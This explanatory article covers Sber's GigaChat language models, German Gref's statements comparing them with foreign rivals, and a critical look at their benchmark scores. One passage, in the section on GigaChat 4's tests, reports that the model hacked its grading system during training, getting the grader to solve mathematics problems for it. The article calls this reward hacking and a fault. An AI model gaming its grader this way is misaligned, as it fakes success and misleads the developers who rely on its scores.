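# German Gref and GigaChat, Sber's Answer to ChatGPT

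## What is GigaChat, and how has it developed since 2023?

GigaChat is a family of large language models from Sber, Russia's largest bank, and a chatbot that runs on them. A large language model is a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it answer questions and write prose and code. Sber opened GigaChat to its first testers in April 2023 as a rival to ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, and released the fourth generation on 26 November 2026.

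Sber is the brand name of Sberbank, a bank controlled by the Russian state. The National Wealth Fund, a government reserve, holds 50 per cent of the bank plus one voting share, according to Faisal (2026) in *Russia's Sber Releases GigaChat 4*. German Gref has run the bank since 2007, after seven years as Russia's economy minister. Under Gref, it has invested heavily in technology, partly to make Russia less dependent on imports. That aim became far more pressing once Western countries sharply cut exports to Russia and imposed sanctions over Ukraine, as Marrow reported for Reuters in *Russia's Sberbank releases ChatGPT rival GigaChat*.

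### From the first test to GigaChat 2

Sber launched GigaChat on 24 April 2023, but only people with an invitation could try it. OpenAI did not officially offer ChatGPT, the best-known chatbot, in Russia. Sber promoted GigaChat as better at handling Russian than foreign systems.

The first GigaChat was an ensemble of models, called NeONKA by Sber, that users reached through one chat window. ruGPT-3.5 generated the text, and Kandinsky 2.1 generated pictures. ruGPT-3.5 had 13 billion parameters, the numbers in a model that training adjusts. Their count is a rough measure of a model's size.

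In 2024 Sber moved to a line of three models, Lite, Pro and MAX. It kept their weights private and offered access through a website, a Telegram bot and a programming interface for businesses. *GigaChat Family* (2025), a paper by the GigaChat team, describes this period. By March 2025 the line had reached its second generation, GigaChat 2, again in three versions. Anyone could chat with the MAX version free on the web, by text or voice, and registered users could also upload files.

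The same paper documents a much smaller model that Sber did give away, and which mattered more to later development than its size suggests. It has 20 billion parameters but uses only about 3.3 billion at a time. This is because it is a mixture of experts, a design that splits much of the network into many sub-networks and runs only a few of them for each piece of text. The GigaChat team found that this doubled training speed and cut response delay by 40 per cent compared with conventional models of about 8 billion parameters. The team also built a new tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, which are the units a model reads and writes, usually words or parts of words. Tokenizers designed mainly for English tend to split Russian words into many fragments, which makes Russian text slower and more expensive to process, so the new tokenizer was a practical gain for Russian users.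 Still, about 64 per cent of the web text used for training, by volume, was in English and 26 per cent was in Russian.

### The Ultra models

With the third generation Sber changed two things together. The flagship became very large, and Sber published its weights for anyone to download.

| Model | Date | Parameters | Active per token | Context window (tokens) | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
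| GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview | 19 November 2025 | 702 billion | 36 billion | about 131,000 | First flagship with open weights |
| GigaChat 3.1 Ultra | 21 March 2026 | 702 billion | 36 billion | about 262,000 | Better data and fuller training on answers |
| GigaChat 3.5 Ultra | 6 July 2026 | 432 billion | 28 billion | about 262,000 | Smaller, with cheaper handling of long texts |
| GigaChat 4 | 26 November 2026 | 708 billion | 41 billion | 1,048,576 | Agent functions, two answering modes in one model |

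The cloud provider immers.cloud gives the date for the first of these in its catalogue entry, *gigachat3 702b a36b preview*. Sber's release notes describe the model as inspired by DeepSeek V3, a Chinese design, but trained from scratch on Sber's own collection of text.

The preview was unfinished. Sber had skipped direct preference optimisation, a stage of training in which developers show a model pairs of answers, one better and one worse, and adjust it towards the better. In Sber's own head-to-head comparisons of answers, the preview did worse than the older GigaChat 2 MAX. GigaChat 3.1 Ultra, which immers.cloud's *gigachat3.1 702b a36b* dates to 21 March 2026, has the same number of parameters but includes the missing stage. Sber explains in its model card, *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra*, that it took the bad answers from the preview's own output, so that the training addressed mistakes the model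 really made, such as getting stuck repeating itself. Sber also added more material on mathematics, finance, medicine and the sciences, and tightened its checks on the data. The wider training collection included about 5.5 trillion tokens of synthetic text, which other models had produced.

GigaChat 3.5 Ultra followed in July, free to chatbot users and open to developers, the business daily Ведомости reported in *«Сбер» представил новую флагманскую ИИ-модель GigaChat 3.5 Ultra* (2026). It is about 40 per cent smaller than its predecessor and, by Sber's account, better at code, mathematics and tasks that use outside tools. Sber's model card, *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, gives two main reasons. The first is a new arrangement of the layers that handle long texts, which needs roughly a quarter of the memory for each token of the conversation. The second is online reinforcement learning, in which the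 model writes answers during training and shifts towards those that score well. Sber credits this step with most of the gain in following instructions. It also trained the model to predict several tokens at once, which can roughly double how fast it generates text.

GigaChat 3.5 Ultra answered without first reasoning through the problem. Sber released a separate model for that, GigaChat 3.5 Reasoning, on 10 September 2026. Sber presented it as the only open Russian model with a reasoning mode, according to Ведомости's *«Сбер» выпустил первую в России открытую модель ИИ с режимом рассуждений* (2026).

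GigaChat 4 combines both modes in a single set of weights again, and the user or developer picks one for each request. Sber announced it at AI Journey, its annual conference in Moscow. It has 708 billion parameters, barely more than the preview of a year earlier. Nearly all the changes are in how the model handles long texts, how much text it learned from and what Sber trained it to do with tools.

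### How a mixture of experts works

The figures for GigaChat 4's design come from Sber's technical report, which Antipov (2026) summarises for the Russian security site SecurityLab in *Сбер выпустил ИИ-монстра с 708 млрд параметров. Забрать его может любой*.

The model turns each token in a text into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, each of which alters them slightly. Most layers in this kind of model contain a block of experts, which are small neural networks. Each block in GigaChat 4 has 256 experts. The experts develop any specialities during training, without being assigned subjects.

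When a token reaches the block, a small component called the router gives each of the 256 experts a score for that token. The eight with the highest scores process it and the other 248 do nothing. One further expert, the shared one, processes every token regardless, which is useful for things that all text needs, such as basic grammar. The block then adds up the results, giving more weight to experts with higher scores. In symbols, if *x* is the token's list of numbers, the output is

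*y* = *S*(*x*) + *g*₁*E*₁(*x*) + … + *g*₈*E*₈(*x*),

where *S* is the shared expert, the *E*s are the eight chosen ones and the *g*s are their weights. The result goes on to the next layer, where another router makes a fresh choice from another 256 experts. The next token may take a quite different route.

The model uses only about 41 billion of its 708 billion parameters for each token, or just under 6 per cent. This is higher than the share of experts it uses (nine of 257, or 3.5 per cent) because every token also passes through the parts of the network outside the experts. A conventional model of the same size would need around seventeen times as much computation per token.

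This design reduces computation but not memory use, because any expert might be needed for the next token and all 708 billion parameters must therefore stay loaded on the chips. In the compact FP8 format, each parameter takes one byte, so the weights fill about 708 gigabytes. A standard server for this work has eight Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each, or 640 in total, so Sber lists two such servers, with 1,280 gigabytes between them. The remaining 570 or so can hold the working memory for users' conversations. In the more precise BF16 format, each parameter takes two bytes and the weights fill 1,416 gigabytes, which is too much even for two servers. Faisal reports that this version requires four.

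### A longer window, more text and agents

The context window is the number of tokens a model can take into account at once. GigaChat 4 has a context window of 1,048,576 tokens, four times that of GigaChat 3.5. In its launch announcement, published by CNews as *Сбербанк представил GigaChat 4* (2026), Sber puts this at 2,000 to 2,500 pages, enough for a bundle of contracts or the whole code of a software project.

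Windows of this length require a lot of memory and computing time in an ordinary model. Its attention layers, which relate words to each other, store a record of every earlier token and process all of it to produce each new one, so both requirements grow with the text. GigaChat 4 avoids most of this growth by combining two kinds of layer. In 48 layers, the model keeps a compressed summary of everything so far and updates it with each token, but the summary stays the same size however long the text becomes. The summary inevitably loses detail, so the other 16 layers still have access to the earlier text, but they select the passages that seem most relevant and skip the rest. These layers use DeepSeek Sparse Attention, a technique from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek.

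Sber also raised its target for pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, from about 11 trillion tokens to 20 trillion, Antipov reports. Web pages, program code, electronic documents and mathematical problems made up most of the training text. Besides Russian and English, it included Chinese, Arabic, French, German, Japanese and languages of Russia's smaller peoples.

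Sber puts GigaChat 4's agent functions first. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps instead of returning one answer. GigaChat 4 can draw up a plan, call outside tools, run code, check the result and correct errors. According to Sber's announcement on CNews, it can work this way in the background for several hours. Sber gives the example of building a game or an application, which takes the model more than a hundred steps from design to finished product. The long context window helps with such tasks because every file the model opens and every search result takes up space in it, and an agent that runs out of space loses track of what it was doing.

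To do this, the model needs a harness, a program that gives it access to files, code, search and other services, and passes the results back. How well GigaChat 4 performs over several hours will depend on the harness as well as the model's weights. The claim that it can work unattended for hours comes from Sber itself.

### Two licences

Sber published the flagship under the MIT licence, one of the most permissive software licences. Anyone may use, change or redistribute the model, or build it into a commercial product, without paying a fee. Besides the finished weights, the release includes the base version, from before the model was trained to act as an assistant, and snapshots from earlier points in training. Both are useful to researchers and to firms that want to train the model further on their own data. Antipov does not list the training text among the released items.

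Sber released GigaChat 4 37B alongside the flagship. It is a compact model with 37 billion parameters, about 4 billion of them active per token. It keeps the million-token window, the tools and both answering modes. Its weights take up about 40 gigabytes, so it can run on a single H100 chip. According to *Сбер выпустил самую быструю и эффективную модель линейки GigaChat* (2026), a Sber advertisement in the Nizhny Novgorod news outlet В городе N, Sber trained the model from scratch rather than shrinking the flagship.

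Sber released the small model under a much tighter licence, which covers only individuals and non-commercial use. Businesses are meant to get it through a paid catalogue, Evolution Foundation Models. A small company could afford to run this model but needs a separate agreement to do so, while the model that anyone may use commercially needs sixteen data-centre chips. The small model is advertised for installation on companies' own machines, which the public licence does not allow. Sber is plausibly giving away the model few can run and charging for the one more customers would want, though it has its own explanation for the openness. Anton Frolov, the senior vice-president in charge of generative AI, said in October 2026 that open models are a tool of influence on AI worldwide and that all of Sber's flagships are public, as Фещук (2026) reported in *В Сбербанке оценили влияние политики открытости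 при создании ИИ-моделей*. That is true from GigaChat 3 onwards, but the earlier MAX models stayed closed.

US blocking sanctions on Sber are a bigger obstacle than the licence for some users. Faisal advises anyone in the United States to check the legal position before downloading the weights.

### Cost and use

Three days before the launch, experts consulted by Vedomosti estimated that the new model cost 4 to 6 billion roubles to develop, very roughly 50 to 75 million US dollars (*«Сбер» представит крупнейшую российскую языковую модель в конце ноября*, 2026). This is an outside estimate and should be read only as an order of magnitude. Such figures also depend heavily on what they include, because the final training run is only one part of the cost, alongside salaries, data, failed experiments and chips.

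Download counts give some evidence of how widely developers have taken up the open models. On Hugging Face, the American site where Sber publishes its weights, the main version of GigaChat 3.5 Ultra had 1,308 downloads in a month and the main version of GigaChat 3.1 Ultra had 195. These numbers are low, but few organisations have the hardware for models of this size, and the counts exclude the other formats in which Sber offers the same weights. They also exclude people who use GigaChat through Sber's chatbot or business interface, who must be the great majority of users, so they do not show the size of GigaChat's audience in Russia.

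## What has Gref said about GigaChat beside GPT-4 and other foreign models?

German Gref has rarely compared GigaChat directly with a foreign model. The clearest case is from May 2024, when he repeated a magazine's judgement that GigaChat answered better in Russian than ChatGPT 3.5. He is not known to have said that it matches or beats GPT-4, the stronger model OpenAI released in March 2023, though Kremlin transcripts or the records of Sber's shareholder meetings could contain such a claim. In 2026 he spoke mostly about how far Russian models trail Chinese ones, and put the gap at six to eight months.

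### The launch

On 24 April 2023, the day Sber opened the first GigaChat to invited testers, Gref called it "a breakthrough for the larger universe of Russian technology", according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Sberbank Launches Own Version of ChatGPT* (2023). He added that students and even researchers could use it for serious scientific work. This was generous praise for a system whose text model had 13 billion parameters and which almost nobody outside Sber had tried. He named no test, and calling GigaChat a breakthrough for Russian technology did not amount to claiming that it had caught up with ChatGPT.

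When Gref contrasted GigaChat with foreign models, he focused on openness. Russian Search News quotes him as calling GigaChat "unique in its open architecture" and saying its counterparts abroad followed a "Closed AI" course, a dig at OpenAI's name. It is hard to know what he meant by "open", since testers had to get in through a closed Telegram channel and Sber did not publish the weights of a flagship model until November 2025. He may have been thinking of the ensemble of models behind the chatbot.

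According to Reuters, Sber said that GigaChat communicated more intelligently in Russian than foreign neural networks. GigaChat could also generate images, which ChatGPT could not yet do.

In November 2023 Sber announced an update at AI Journey, and this time its press service compared the new GigaChat model with the old one, not with any foreign model. Sber's own team judged the new model's answers 23 per cent better overall and 25 per cent better on facts, according to the state news agency TASS.

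### ChatGPT 3.5, but not GPT-4

Gref made his one direct comparison in an interview with the Chinese newspaper China Daily, published on 17 May 2024 (Yuan, 2024, *Sber cuts out its own path in world of artificial intelligence*). Citing the magazine Arabian Business, he said that GigaChat was one of the five best AI services in the world and that its Pro version had beaten ChatGPT 3.5 "in the quality of replies in the Russian language".

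The second half of that is a narrow claim, since it covers only Russian and compares GigaChat with GPT-3.5, a 2022 model that OpenAI had already replaced at the top of its range with GPT-4. Beating GPT-3.5 in Russian in spring 2024 was a respectable result for a Russian developer, but it did not put GigaChat level with the best American models. The "five best" claim is much broader and much weaker. Gref gave no ranking criteria or test for either claim, and both rest on the magazine's authority.

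In the same interview, he counted GigaChat among the world's first models to pass two exams, the social studies paper for university applicants and the one that medical students take to graduate. A pass shows that a model met a fixed standard, but not how its score compares with a competitor's. Yuan also quotes him as saying that GigaChat was "available as open-source", although Sber kept the weights of GigaChat Pro private.

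The claim about the GPT-4 family comes from Sber's press service, not from Gref. *Sber Launches GigaChat 2.0* (www1.ru, 2025) reports the bank's March 2025 announcement that GigaChat 2 MAX outperformed GPT-4o, a later member of that family, and Meta's open model LLaMA 70B in international tests. The bank also said that the model held a leading place on the Russian benchmark MERA. Readers who remember Gref saying that GigaChat beats GPT-4 may be thinking of this announcement.

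### The top five, and a gap of six to eight months

By 2026 Gref was talking about countries rather than single products. Reuters reported that in May, during Vladimir Putin's visit to China, Gref told state television he hoped to run GigaChat on Chinese chips. On 5 June he spoke at Sber's business breakfast at the St Petersburg International Economic Forum, Russia's main annual business gathering. Sber's flagship model at the time was GigaChat 3.1 Ultra.

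According to TASS (2026), he said there that Russia was "definitely among the five countries that belong to this club". He justified this by pointing out that Russia has its own national models, and people and companies with all the skills needed to develop foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build. Despite the similar wording, this is a different claim from the "five best" of 2024. It is about being able to develop such models, which a country can do even if its models are well behind the leaders.

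Gref then said that the lag behind China was about six to eight months by Sber's own estimates, that it was "not critical", and that its main cause was a shortage of computing capacity, according to *Herman Gref on AI development gap* on the transcript site CEOInterviews. In the site's summary of the speech, he calls the United States the absolute leader and says China is about half a year behind in development but ahead in putting AI to use. TASS adds that Gref expected the gap with other countries to narrow, though this is the agency's paraphrase, not a direct quote.

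Outsiders have judged Russia's position more harshly. Russia ranked 31st of 83 countries in late 2024, behind India and Brazil, on the British company Tortoise Media's Global AI Index, Reuters noted. The index covers implementation, innovation and investment, so a country could rank 31st and still belong to Gref's club by being able to train a large model. Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary published seven weeks after the speech, rejects the idea that Russia is in the race. Unlike Gref, Kiselev blames the concentration of political power in a small circle for technological stagnation, which, if right, means that more chips would not be enough to end it.

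### September 2026

Gref was more pessimistic by the autumn. On 23 September he spoke at GigaConf, Sber's technology conference. Sber's flagship model was then GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, and its separate reasoning model was less than two weeks old. "We are still behind, and I am afraid this lag will persist", he said, according to the radio station Говорит Москва (2026). He said GigaChat was about six months behind Chinese models "by all estimates". That was at the low end of the range he gave in June, but his outlook was worse because he now feared the gap would last, with only its size in question.

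Gref attributed the lag to computing power. He argued that the winner today is whoever can run many experiments in parallel. Developers cannot tell in advance which mixture of data or change to a model's design will help, so they test ideas in smaller training runs and use the successful ones in the big one. A laboratory with ten times the chips can test roughly ten times as many ideas in a month. On this account, a lag caused by hardware does not fade as a team gains experience, because the better-equipped rival keeps learning faster. Gref said Russian teams matched Chinese ones in everything except computing power. He put China about six months behind the United States for the same reason, according to Афонина (2026) on the news site Life.ru.

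There is evidence against this from within Sber. Alexander Vedyakhin, its first deputy chief executive, said in February 2025 that DeepSeek had matched the quality of American models with limited resources, according to www1.ru's *AI with a Chinese Accent* (2025). If engineering could make up for a lack of chips at DeepSeek, a lack of chips cannot fully explain Sber's results. Still, DeepSeek's "limited" resources may be much greater than Sber's. An executive who blames a hardware shortage is also making a case for more hardware. Maxim Oreshkin, deputy head of Putin's administration, argued at the same conference that making models bigger and better runs into limits, and that it matters more how people use a model and build it into their work.

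Within a week, Gref returned to the subject at a cybersecurity conference, where he stressed that developing Russian AI is very difficult in present conditions, as Убодоев (2026) reported for the radio station Business FM. Alexander Krainov, director of AI development at the Russian technology company Yandex, agreed and said that unequal access to computing power will leave Russia behind. His agreement carries some weight because Yandex is Sber's main Russian competitor in language models and has no reason to make excuses for GigaChat, although it shares Sber's interest in getting more computing power. Business FM also reported that participants in the conference expected the gap with the United States and China to widen.

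### Six months, twelve months or one

Two other Sber managers also gave figures in October. Anton Frolov, the head of generative AI, said on 9 October that Sber was about six months behind Chinese models and "probably" about twelve behind the top American ones. This fits Gref's September figures, which put Sber six months behind China and China six months behind the United States. Frolov also blamed access to chips, but said developers who follow others can optimise and spend far less. *В Сбербанке сообщили о темпах и основных векторах развития ИИ-моделей в России* (Фещук, 2026) reported that he thought Sber worked a hundred times more cheaply. The hundredfold figure is his guess, but some saving is plausible because a follower can avoid approaches that have already failed, as Sber did when it took the design of GigaChat 3 largely from DeepSeek.

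Twenty days later, Dmitry Solntsev, who runs Sber's Siberian regional bank, gave a smaller estimate of the gap. He told a forum in Novosibirsk that GigaChat was only one month behind the latest DeepSeek, having started a year behind. Век reported the remark in *GigaChat отстаёт от DeepSeek всего на месяц заявил президент Сибирского банка Сбербанка* (2026).

| Date | Speaker | Compared with | Lag |
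|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Vedyakhin | United States and China | 6 to 9 months |
| November 2025 | Vedyakhin | United States and China | 6 to 9 months |
| 5 June 2026 | Gref | China | 6 to 8 months |
| 23 September 2026 | Gref | Chinese models | about 6 months |
| 9 October 2026 | Frolov | Chinese models | about 6 months |
| 9 October 2026 | Frolov | Leading American models | about 12 months |
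| 29 October 2026 | Solntsev | Latest DeepSeek | 1 month |

Vedyakhin gave both of his estimates to Reuters. In the second interview, which The Kathmandu Post (2025) reprinted, he also said he expected the gap in computing to grow.

Sber did not catch up by five months in October, since it released no new flagship between Frolov's interview and Solntsev's speech. Solntsev may have known of unreleased work. GigaChat 4 came out four weeks later, so he could have been counting the days until its release, but this is a guess, and Век gives no method. GigaChat also cannot have started a year behind DeepSeek, as he claimed, because DeepSeek had not yet released a model when GigaChat launched in April 2023. Frolov's estimate deserves more weight because he runs the work on the models, while Solntsev runs a regional bank.

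Even careful people could disagree by several months, though, because a lag in months is not one quantity. The most natural definition goes by scores. Take GigaChat's score on some test at date *t*, and find the earliest date *u* at which the rival had scored at least as well. The lag is then

*L* = *t* − *u*.

In an invented example, a Chinese laboratory's best model scores 50 in January, 60 in April and 80 in July, and a new GigaChat scores 60 in October. The rival reached 60 in April, so GigaChat is six months behind. Another method starts from the current gap of 20 points. The rival gained 30 points in six months, or five a month, so the gap equals four months. A third method compares only the release dates of the latest models, July and October, and gives three months. All three methods use correct facts, but the third is the most flattering to GigaChat and the least informative, because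 it ignores how good the models are.

The choice of task matters as much. In the remarks reported by www1.ru, Vedyakhin said that when Sber compared DeepSeek's models with GigaChat MAX in early 2025, DeepSeek was ahead on scientific tasks and the two were about level in banking. Sber's managers could therefore honestly cite either a lag or rough parity. The choice of rival also matters, as Frolov's two figures show. "Chinese models" can mean the best Chinese model on each task or one laboratory's models.

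Estimates of the lag also depend on when they are made. Between GigaChat releases, the lag grows by a day every day, even if the rival releases nothing new, and it drops when the next version appears. Sber's last four flagship models came out between three and a half and nearly five months apart, so estimates made just before and just after a launch can differ by months.

A lag can stay the same in months while the gap in what the models can do grows. Since late 2024, Sber's managers have put their lag at "about six months" or a little more. bne IntelliNews' *Russian AI accelerates but sanctions leave it trailing global leaders* (2025) reports that Russian industry leaders gave the same six-month estimate in September 2025. But in November 2026 Gref said that progress in AI had sped up two to three times during the year. If he is right, six months now covers two to three times as much improvement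 as it used to, so a team with a constant lag has fallen further behind. Gref, Frolov and Solntsev named no test in their reported remarks, so their estimates can't be reproduced.

Vedyakhin was blunter in June 2026 about the "sovereign" models that Sber offers to other countries. He told Bryanski and Fabrichnaya of Reuters that such a model would start out slower and "not as smart as Anthropic, Grok, or DeepSeek". He was talking about models trained on local content for foreign customers, not about GigaChat itself.

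### Whether to trust it

Gref has also been cautious about AI in general, including his own bank's. At GigaConf he said that agents had been at most 55 per cent accurate a year earlier. They had since become reliable at carrying out tasks, he said, but how far to trust them with complex ones was "a big question" that each company should answer by weighing its own risks. He said that large models had already overtaken the best experts in finance, but that they needed more work before anyone could rely on them as much as on the conventional systems that banks have built up over decades, the news agency ПРАЙМ (2026) reported.

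Those two statements are compatible, because a model that gives expert-level answers most of the time is impressive as an adviser but too unreliable for a payments system. If each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time and an error at any step spoils the result, an agent gets a hundred-step task right only about 37 per cent of the time (0.99^100). Real agents can catch and repair some of their mistakes, but this compounding of errors is why a model can beat experts at single questions and still be a poor choice for unsupervised work.

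A month later, on 23 October, Gref told a conference of Sber's corporate university that AI is still "a baby", however frightening or advanced it may seem. According to the state news agency РИА Новости, he argued that nearly all of today's AI consists of language models, which learn from what people have written. He said they are quick and miss no patterns, but cover only the intellect and not feelings or emotional intelligence. The same day he called the pace of development probably one of the biggest challenges of the moment. He admitted that about two years earlier he had been anxious because he could see where things were heading, but not where they would stop or what would be left for people to do. That worry had passed, but new ones had replaced it, ПРАЙМ reported.

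On 26 November, Sber presented GigaChat 4 at AI Journey as a model that can act autonomously, according to ПРАЙМ. Gref told the conference that AI had made more progress in 2026 than in at least the previous three years and had moved from virtual space into the real world, according to РИА Новости's *Греф отметил прогресс в развитии ИИ в 2026 году* (2026). His praise covered the whole field, most of which is American and Chinese. The same day, Sber promised that GigaChat 4 could work unattended for hours. Nine weeks earlier, Gref had called trust a big question for that kind of work.

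## How good is GigaChat in tests?

GigaChat does well in tests of Russian but much less well in tests of hard academic knowledge. In spring 2025 its best version scored slightly below the leading American and Chinese models on MERA, the best-known Russian-language benchmark. By Sber's measurements, GigaChat 4 is close to the strongest open models at programming tasks but correctly answers little more than half as many difficult academic questions as a DeepSeek model. Sber ran most of these tests itself or helped universities run them.

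### How MERA works

MERA is a fixed set of tasks with a public leaderboard. A developer runs MERA's program, which puts the same questions to every model, and uploads the answers. The site marks them against solutions that it keeps private, so nobody can simply train a model on the answers. Fifteen tasks count towards the total, including questions from the Russian school-leaving exam, quiz trivia, sentences with ambiguous pronouns, arithmetic, elementary science and short Python programs. Another eight tasks have public answers and do not count towards the total.

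The total is the plain average of the fifteen task scores, each between 0 and 1:

*T* = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*₁₅) / 15.

If a task has two or three measures, MERA averages those first. GigaChat 2 MAX's fifteen task scores add up to about 10.06, and dividing by fifteen gives its total score of 0.670. The human result is 0.852.

Sber calls MERA independent, but the leaderboard belongs to the AI Alliance, a Russian industry association that Sber founded with Yandex and other companies. Some of the researchers who helped design MERA also worked on GigaChat. Alena Fenogenova, lead author of the 2024 paper that introduced MERA, is also an author of *GigaChat Family*, the GigaChat team's own paper, which credits her with work on evaluation and with coordinating the research. Artem Chervyakov and Nikita Savushkin are also authors of both papers, and Savushkin worked on the data for GigaChat's later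 training.

That is not evidence of cheating, and keeping the answers private gives some protection, but familiarity with the kinds of question could still help. In one task, ruModAr, the model sees sums with an altered rule (for example, every result is one too high) and must apply the rule to a new sum. GigaChat's small open model scored 0.853, well above GPT-4o's 0.729, though it is far weaker than GPT-4o overall. Its base version, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, scored 0.608. The later training probably included similar exercises, which is legitimate but makes the score a poor guide to general ability. Foreign models may also have lost marks for answering in the wrong format.

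### Was GigaChat 2 MAX first?

Sber announced in March 2025 that GigaChat 2 MAX ranked first among AI models on the MERA benchmark. Lokmat Times' *Sber presents new neural network GigaChat 2.0* (2025) reported this on 13 March. DT Next's fuller version, *Sber presents new neural network GigaChat 2.0*, adds that the new models beat GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two other foreign models "across multiple metrics". Andrey Belevtsev, Sber's head of technology development, said GigaChat was on par with the world's best.

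The GigaChat team's own results do not support first place:

| Entry | Total | School exam in Russian | Altered arithmetic | Pronouns | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.852 | 0.701 | 0.942 | 0.835 | 0.796 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.682 | 0.536 | 0.919 | 0.788 | 0.890 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.677 | 0.499 | 0.718 | 0.612 | 0.882 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.675 | 0.433 | 0.707 | 0.627 | 0.868 |
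| GigaChat 2 MAX | 0.670 | 0.581 | 0.963 | 0.642 | 0.864 |
| GPT-4o | 0.642 | 0.457 | 0.729 | 0.496 | 0.874 |

The scores support the narrower claim. GigaChat 2 MAX beat GPT-4o on the total and on three of the four tasks shown here. It beat DeepSeek V3 on the same three tasks, although DeepSeek had the higher total. GigaChat's best result was on the school exam in Russian, where it outscored every foreign model in the table. It came last of the five models on general knowledge.

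The claim to first place may have been true for a short time. According to MERA's *GigaChat 2 Max* (2025), Sber's team submitted the model on 12 March, a day before the announcement. MERA ranks only models that have been submitted, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was then less than three weeks old. GigaChat was seventh by April, and Clark (2025), in *Import AI 417*, reported it in sixth place in June. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes Claude, was inclined to believe the scores, but concluded that Russia would not compete at the frontier if GigaChat was typical of its models.

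The top scores were so close that the difference between second and fourth place on this table means little. Sber later gave GigaChat 2 MAX's total as 0.663 instead of 0.670, a difference as large as the gap between GigaChat and DeepSeek V3. One badly formatted answer might have lowered the total by as much. On a set of elementary science questions, GigaChat 2 MAX got 94.8 per cent right but scored only 0.761 on the second measure, which averages performance over the possible answers. If the model once gave an answer outside the four options, the scoring would count a fifth option with a score of zero, and 0.95 × 4/5 is 0.76. Without that penalty, its total would have been about 0.677, level with DeepSeek.

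The announcement also said that GigaChat 2 MAX beat its foreign counterparts on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. *GigaChat Family* reports a score of 87.1 per cent but compares the model only with open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, so the paper does not support the claim about GPT-4o. In July 2025, MERA's team tested the model on a separate set of harder programming tasks, and it passed only about a third of those from real software projects.

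### A higher score and a lower place

Sber claimed first place again for the preview of GigaChat 3 Ultra in November 2025. Sber's *GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview (702B-A36B)* gives a MERA total of 0.683, just above the 0.682 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had scored months earlier. Four months later Sber submitted GigaChat 3.1 Ultra, which scored 0.712 and ranked 22nd as of May 2026.

GigaChat's score rose by 0.042 in a year, but it fell fifteen places. Other developers had improved faster or entered more models. The gains were also uneven. Earlier results come from MERA's *GigaChat-Pro* (2024), which omitted some required tasks, so only its scores on individual tasks are comparable.

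| Task | GigaChat Pro, July 2024 | GigaChat 2 MAX, March 2025 | GigaChat 3.1 Ultra, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School exam in Russian | 0.338 | 0.581 | 0.686 |
| Pronouns | 0.585 | 0.642 | 0.662 |
| Altered arithmetic | 0.866 | 0.963 | 0.970 |
| Arithmetic in several steps | 0.273 | 0.476 | 0.485 |
| Mathematics and logic | 0.467 | 0.815 | 0.800 |

GigaChat has nearly reached the human score of 0.701 on the school exam, where it ranked ninth. It made no progress in mathematics and logic in the second year. Its lowest ranks among the fifteen tasks that count towards the total were 70th for questions that require combining facts from two texts and 62nd for finding the longest sequence that two strings share.

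Sber instructed the model to give only the answer, which probably lowered its arithmetic scores. This instruction prevents format errors, but it makes the model do long calculations without writing out the steps. MERA scores obtained this way measure quick answers and are weak evidence of what the newer versions can do when they reason first.

### GigaChat 4 on programming and hard questions

Sber's technical report on GigaChat 4 uses three tests that are standard abroad. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real problems from open Python projects. The model gets the code and a description of the bug, and succeeds if its fix passes the project's tests. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks that a model must complete by typing commands into a computer, such as installing software or recovering data. HLE, short for Humanity's Last Exam, has about 2,500 questions that specialists wrote to be very hard, in subjects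 from mathematics to ancient languages.

The table combines the report's figures, as Antipov gives them, with two of Sber's own composite scores from the launch announcement.

| Test | GigaChat 4 | DeepSeek 4.1 | GLM-5.3 | Mistral 4 Large | Qwen 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, % | 80.89 | – | – | – | – |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, % | 71.26 | 61.80 | 71.67 | 77.78 | – |
| HLE, % | 23.91 | 43.42 | – | – | – |
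| Dialogue in Russian, points | 86 | – | 73 | – | 82 |
| General tasks, points | 87 | 87 | 82 | – | 82 |

All four rivals are open models, three of them Chinese and one from France's Mistral. The comparison includes no American models and leaves out the strongest closed systems. The DeepSeek model is probably V4.1 Flash, the only 4.1 version listed in the announcement. Flash is DeepSeek's lighter line, which makes GigaChat's lead on Terminal-Bench less impressive and its deficit on HLE more serious.

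Terminal-Bench has only 89 tasks, so each is worth 1.1 percentage points. GigaChat 4 and GLM-5.3 are less than one task apart, so they are level. The lead over DeepSeek is eight or nine tasks, which could still be partly luck because the standard error of a 71 per cent score on 89 tasks is nearly five points. The HLE gap of almost 20 points, on a far larger set of questions, is much too big to be luck.

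GigaChat 4's improvement over GigaChat 3.5 Ultra is hard to measure because Sber has published two different sets of scores for the older model. In July, Sber's model card listed 42.6 per cent on SWE-bench Verified and 13.48 on Terminal-Bench. Its November technical report lists 64.70 and 30.30. Sber may have used a better harness in November, allowed more steps, or tested the reasoning version that it released in September. The SWE-bench score rose by 22 points, more than the 16 that separate GigaChat 3.5 from GigaChat 4. Sber's scores are therefore hard to compare with those that other laboratories obtained with their own set-ups.

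The launch announcement also boasts that GigaChat 4 was the first Sber model to hack its grading system during training, getting it to solve mathematics problems for the model instead of checking its answers. Researchers call this reward hacking and usually regard it as a fault. Nothing suggests that it affected the published scores, but it is a reason to examine how such a model achieved its scores as well as the scores themselves.

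### Exams at Russian universities

In 2023 HSE University, a leading Moscow university, tested a 29-billion-parameter version of GigaChat on the Unified State Exam in social studies, which Russian school-leavers take for university entrance. It scored 67 points, above both the pass mark of 45 for university applicants and that year's national average of 56.4. An expert marked the answers, then a commission did, by the same rules as for a pupil, according to HSE University's *Specialists from the HSE Institute of Education Confirm GigaChat's Erudition*.

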